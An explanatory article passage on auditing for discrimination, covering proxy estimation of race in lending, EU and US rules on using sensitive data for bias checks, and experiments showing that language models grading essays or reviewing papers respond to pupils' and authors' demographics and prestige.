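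Such lenders and their regulators often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Suppose, ignoring other groups, that 30 per cent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 70 per cent are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds change from 30:70 to 90:70, which gives a 56 per cent chance that the applicant is Black.

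The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Its guesses of race are less accurate for people who changed their name on marriage and for those who live in mixed neighbourhoods. Wrong guesses about individuals matter more because they often do not cancel out in the average. In an invented example, 200 applicants fall into two groups by surname and address. Lender A approves 60 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of white applicants in each group. Lender B approves Black and white applicants at the same rate within each group.

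| | Group 1: 80 Black, 20 white | Group 2: 20 Black, 80 white | True racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by lender A | 64 | 76 | 20 points |
| Approved by lender B | 64 | 76 | 7.2 points |

An auditor who sees only names, addresses and decisions has the same figures for both lenders. Counting everyone in group 1 as Black and everyone in group 2 as white gives an estimated gap of 12 points, which is too small for lender A and too large for lender B. Counting each person in group 1 as 80 per cent Black and each person in group 2 as 20 per cent Black gives an estimate of 7.2 points, which is right for lender B but misses nearly two-thirds of lender A's gap.

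Lender A could produce this result without knowing anyone's race, for example by relying on details of credit history that differ by race even among people with similar names and addresses. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues analysed both kinds of estimate and tested them on mortgage applications, using location to guess race. Assigning each person to a single group usually exaggerated the gap, and how much depended heavily on the cut-off, while weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group tended to understate it.

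### Keeping the attribute in a separate file

A lender can avoid these errors by asking applicants for the attribute and storing the answers under a random number in a separate file that the scoring system cannot access. After the decisions, an auditor matches the two sets of records and calculates the gaps between groups. Mortgage lenders already hold the attribute for monitoring under reporting rules, while the law bars them from using it to decide.

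For other loans, Regulation B lets a lender ask about race or sex to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants why it is asking and that they don't have to answer. Applicants who answer may differ from those who refuse, so the lender should compare the two groups' credit histories and the decisions made on their applications. Lenders also have a reason not to test, since they would have to correct or defend any problem they found. The law protects the results of such tests only if the lender takes corrective action.

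Before using a new model, a lender with the attribute in an audit file could run the check Gillis recommends. The lender would apply the old and new pricing rules to the same past applicants, see whether similar borrowers would pay different prices, and measure whether the gaps between groups had grown. Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, instead compare how much profit the loans to each group produce. They applied this method to about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform.

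Suppose women and men both pay 12 per cent interest, but defaults cost the lender 4 percentage points on loans to women and 7 on loans to men. The lender then earns 8 points from women and 5 from men, so it has charged women too much for their risk. A paired test on sex would miss this, because a model that doesn't use sex as an input always passes. The profit test can reveal it, but doesn't cover people the lender turned away.

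An audit file could also supply the data needed to average out the protected attribute during training, which removes proxy effects from a statistical model. But Gillis doubts that US law allows lenders to include a protected attribute in a model, even to reduce disparities, so a lender may have fewer ways to correct a gap than to measure it.

On 1 May 2026 the CFPB reduced the data that US lenders must report on small-business loans, dropping prices, reasons for refusal and detailed categories of race and ethnicity. Outside auditors can still see who was refused, but without the reasons or the prices other borrowers were charged, they will find it harder to tell whether a gap between groups reflects risk or unequal treatment.

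The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. European data protection law normally restricts the use of these "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud.

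The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit who has access, protect people's identities, keep the data from other organisations and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Sex and age are not special categories, so developers can use them for audits under the ordinary data protection rules.

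The exception as adopted covers a bank that develops its own scoring model but not one that only uses a model it has bought, even though the second bank's applicants may be the ones whose results most need checking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class. The duty to delete the data is also a problem for a lender that replaces its model every year and needs to test each new one. It would have to justify keeping the data for continuing tests or ask a new sample of applicants each time.

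## Experiments on automated grading and reviewing

A lender can leave race out of a scoring model because race would be a separate field in the data. A school that grades essays with a language model can delete the pupil's name just as easily, but the writing itself may suggest the pupil's first language, dialect or social background, and the model has to read the writing to grade it.

### Describing the pupil to the model

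Early experiments gave a model the same piece of writing with different descriptions of its author. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes one by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores according to the pupil's race, social class and type of school. That model is long out of date, and the more detailed recent experiments measure written feedback instead of scores.

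In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. Some prompts added a sentence about the pupil, for example that the pupil was Black or was learning English. For each description, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback it produced. They then measured what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words from the essay topic.

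| Description | Share of its typical words when the prompt said nothing about the pupil | Share when the prompt included the description |
|---|---|---|
| English-language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The same essays got more comments on spelling and verb tenses, and fewer on evidence and counterarguments, when the pupil was described as learning English. When the pupil was described as Black, the essays got more praise, with words such as "powerful", and less criticism of unclear sentences. Praise gives a pupil less to work on than criticism does. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models were picking up human biases, since teachers also soften their criticism of some pupils for fear of seeming unfair.

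The researchers chose the typical words from the same feedback they then counted them in, so the table probably overstates the effect somewhat. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. A school whose software attaches a profile to each essay may therefore gain more from removing the profile than from removing the name. Describing a pupil as white also raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black pupils, from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, so any mention of race seems to prompt some talk of identity.

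Deleting the profile and the name still leaves cues in what the pupil wrote about. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested six models on 600 essays, either stating the author's gender in the prompt or swapping gendered words within the essay, such as "he" and "she". Only the GPT and Llama models reacted to the stated gender. In all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the meaning of the feedback more than the reverse change did. The two changes used different essays, which may explain part of that difference. The models may also have been reacting to the essay's subject, since an essay about a woman driving to work is weak evidence of the author's gender.

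A pupil's tastes can have a similar effect. Punya Mishra's blog describes an experiment with two passages that were identical except that one writer liked classical music and the other liked rap. Several AI tools scored each passage 50 times, and the scores differed.

### What the writing reveals by itself

In 2024 Kwako and Ormerod showed that the internal activations of a model trained to score essays could predict pupils' demographic characteristics. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether a general language model could infer such characteristics when asked, and whether its scoring errors were related to those inferences. They gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American pupils on six topics. In separate requests, the model guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was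 a native English speaker, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8 per cent of essays, and 92 per cent of those guesses were right. It guessed the language background of nearly every writer and was right 82 per cent of the time, averaged across topics, but always answering "native" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The clearest evidence that it could detect language background comes from the essays on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. On those it was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "native".

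Among writers whose language background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its scores were further from the human marks for non-native speakers than for native speakers, by an average of 0.21 points. Among the other writers, its errors were 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. These figures measure only the size of the errors, so we can't tell from them whether non-native speakers got lower marks than they deserved. The errors may also have a cause other than GPT-4o inferring the writer's background, since essays that are easy to recognise as non-native probably contain more language mistakes, which could make them harder to score. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language.

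In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained an open-weight model, Gemma-3-27B, on 480 essays that people had marked, then had it score 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from speakers of 11 languages, and the model saw only the topic and the text. Human examiners had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

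The difference mattered most near the boundaries between bands. Of the essays that examiners had rated low, the model rated 51 per cent of those by European-language speakers as medium, but only 34 per cent of those by East Asian-language speakers. An imbalance in the training essays does not explain this, because the 480 essays included slightly more by Korean speakers (56) than by Spanish speakers (52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

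The gap could still reflect real differences in quality, because each band covers a range of marks, such as 4 to 5 in the high band. Suppose the model agreed perfectly with the examiners. If half of the German speakers in the high band deserved 4 and half deserved 5, while four-fifths of the Japanese speakers deserved 4 and one-fifth deserved 5, the German speakers would average 4.5 and the Japanese speakers 4.2, a gap of 0.3 points without any bias. Some such difference is likely, since examiners rated 61 per cent of the German speakers' essays high and only 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers'. Gayed could not settle the question because the public data contain only the bands.

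### A sentence that resists redaction

An employer can delete a hobby from a résumé without changing the evidence of someone's payroll experience. In an essay, the words that suggest the writer's background may be the same words the examiner has to judge. Suppose a pupil arguing for a ban on phones in schools writes:

"Since two years my school is banning the phones, and the students are learning more."

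"Since two years", "is banning" and "the phones" all suggest that English is not the pupil's first language. Software could rewrite the sentence as "My school banned phones two years ago, and students have learned more since then."

If the essay is part of an English exam, the rewrite removes the mistakes the examiner is supposed to mark. It also changes the argument, which matters even if the exam tests only argument. The pupil did not say whether students are learning more than before the ban, more than students at other schools, or more every year. The rewrite chooses the first meaning, which gives the argument the before-and-after comparison it needs. A pupil who wrote an equally vague sentence in perfect English would not get this help.

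Rewriting is safer when the answer doesn't depend on such details. For example, "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8" can be rewritten as "Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 2x = 8" without changing the mathematics.

### Telling the model to mark only the content

If a school can't redact the style, it can tell the model to disregard it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested such an instruction in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote correct answers to 20 maths, 20 programming and 20 essay questions. They then rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, trying to keep the content the same. They instructed two models not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points out of ten the rewritten essays lost compared with the originals.

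| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In maths and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. The contrast may be partly due to the maths answers being too easy to mark, since both models gave most of them nearly full marks whatever the style.

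The experiment had no version without the instruction, so it cannot show whether the instruction reduced the penalty, increased it or left it unchanged. The human scores applied to each question, not each rewritten answer, so nobody checked whether a person marking only the argument would have found the informal essays just as good. Slang can make a claim less precise, which may explain some of the lost points. Even so, a school could not rely on this instruction to keep style out of the marks.

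### AI reviewers and authors' names

A scientific paper's author and institution are easier to separate from the text, and researchers have tested how AI reviewers rate papers when these details are hidden. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models 330 economics papers. Each paper appeared anonymously, under 20 names and under six universities, making 8,910 versions. The models rated each version from 1 (reject) to 6 (accept as it is).

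GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. That gap was larger than the one between its ratings for papers from the 25 top-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Three of the four models favoured famous economists but rated the women among them below the men. Invented names made no significant difference compared with anonymity. All four models favoured papers from MIT and Harvard, and Gemma rated papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa below the anonymous versions.

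In a separate test on anonymous papers, the models still tended to give higher ratings to papers published in higher-ranked journals. Hiding the authors therefore left the models enough information to judge quality, at least as roughly measured by journal ranking.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models favoured higher-ranked universities over lower-ranked ones, using 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. For papers that the conference had accepted, all nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities, but to very different degrees.

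| Model | Higher-ranked university got the better rating | Lower-ranked university got the better rating | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

The models can also be biased in ways that the final rating does not show. If a model gives a 60 per cent probability to a rating of 6 and 40 per cent to a rating of 7, its final rating is 6 but its weighted average is 6.4. By this average, Ministral favoured the higher-ranked university in 68.6 per cent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6 per cent. A difference of 0.01 counts as a win, so these figures show how consistently the model favoured one university, not by how much. Long publication records and seniority also raised ratings, and one review included the line, "The authors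 are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for recent articles from a leading journal. They used only ten papers but collected 402,500 responses, the most of any of these experiments. They varied the author's name and gave the affiliation as Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1 per cent and raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points. The overall effects of gender and race on quality scores were 0.3 per cent or less. However, women's disadvantage in the rejection rate was 1.6 percentage points greater at the less prestigious universities.

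Showing any author and university lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of only 6.7 per cent. That drop is larger than the 0.5-point penalty for low prestige, so even authors at little-known universities apparently did better with their details visible. Blinding removed their disadvantage relative to authors at Harvard and Stanford but raised the rejection rate for everyone. A journal that switches to anonymous AI review may need to reset its threshold for rejection.

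The model also identified who wrote six of the ten papers after the researchers had removed the names, apparently because its training data included earlier versions and press coverage. It stopped doing so only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. A journal can check that the text it sends to a model contains no names, but the model may still be able to identify who wrote the paper.

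Howell and colleagues argue that blinding is probably more reliable than telling a model to be fair, but they base this on studies of other decisions, such as hiring, and did not test an instruction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also recommend removing authors' details, and they did not test an instruction either. Jadhav and colleagues tested an instruction but no form of redaction. None of these grading and reviewing experiments uses the same work to compare redaction with an instruction to ignore information.

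### Remedies for grading

The easiest remedy is anonymous submission, where the school replaces the pupil's name with a number and withholds their profile. If the mark is supposed to reflect only the work, the grader needs neither. The essay's subject and style may still reveal something about the pupil. Feedback is harder to anonymise because a pupil with a learning disability may benefit from simpler explanations. The school could have one copy of the model choose the points to raise from the anonymous essay, then have another adapt the wording to the pupil. The school would have to check that the second copy did not drop the tougher criticisms.

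A rubric can keep language out of the mark when the exam is not testing it. The maths and programming results suggest making the rubric as specific as possible, for example by giving one mark for each cause of a war that the pupil explains correctly. An instruction such as "Judge the quality of the argument" leaves more room for style to affect the score. A school could go further by having one model list the pupil's claims and evidence, and a fresh copy mark only the list. This would redact the style, but the first model might make a vague argument clearer when summarising it, as in the sentence about phones. When language counts, it should have its own mark, based on the unaltered essay, so that language mistakes do not also lower the mark for argument.

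The school can test a rubric by submitting each essay in its original wording and again after a person has corrected the language without changing the argument. If the content mark rises after the correction, language is still affecting that mark. For names and pronouns, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) offers a useful design from university admissions. Its audit turned essays, recommendation letters and résumés into templates and produced male, female, gender-neutral and original versions of each. Adding an instruction to ignore gender to some of these versions would provide the missing comparison between redacting gender and telling the AI to ignore it.

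A school can check its whole grading system against blind human marks. The Hechinger Report describes an analysis by the testing organisation ETS, in which GPT-4o re-marked essays that expert raters had already scored from 1 to 6. Neither the raters nor the model was given the pupils' race, but Asian American pupils lost more points than others under AI grading. The school should keep the exact marks, to avoid the uncertainty that the broad bands created in the TOEFL study. Human markers also read the same prose as the model, so if they too mark down non-native phrasing in an exam on argument, the model's marks could match theirs perfectly and still be unfair.

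Human markers should not see the model's grade before they decide on their own. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed work with deliberately wrong grades. When a grade was too harsh, the unfairness was 22 per cent larger if the grade was labelled as AI-generated. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a trial that puts random names on identical scripts and studies how AI tools interact with teachers' biases. Such a trial can measure the bias in the final mark, after both the model and the teacher have influenced it.
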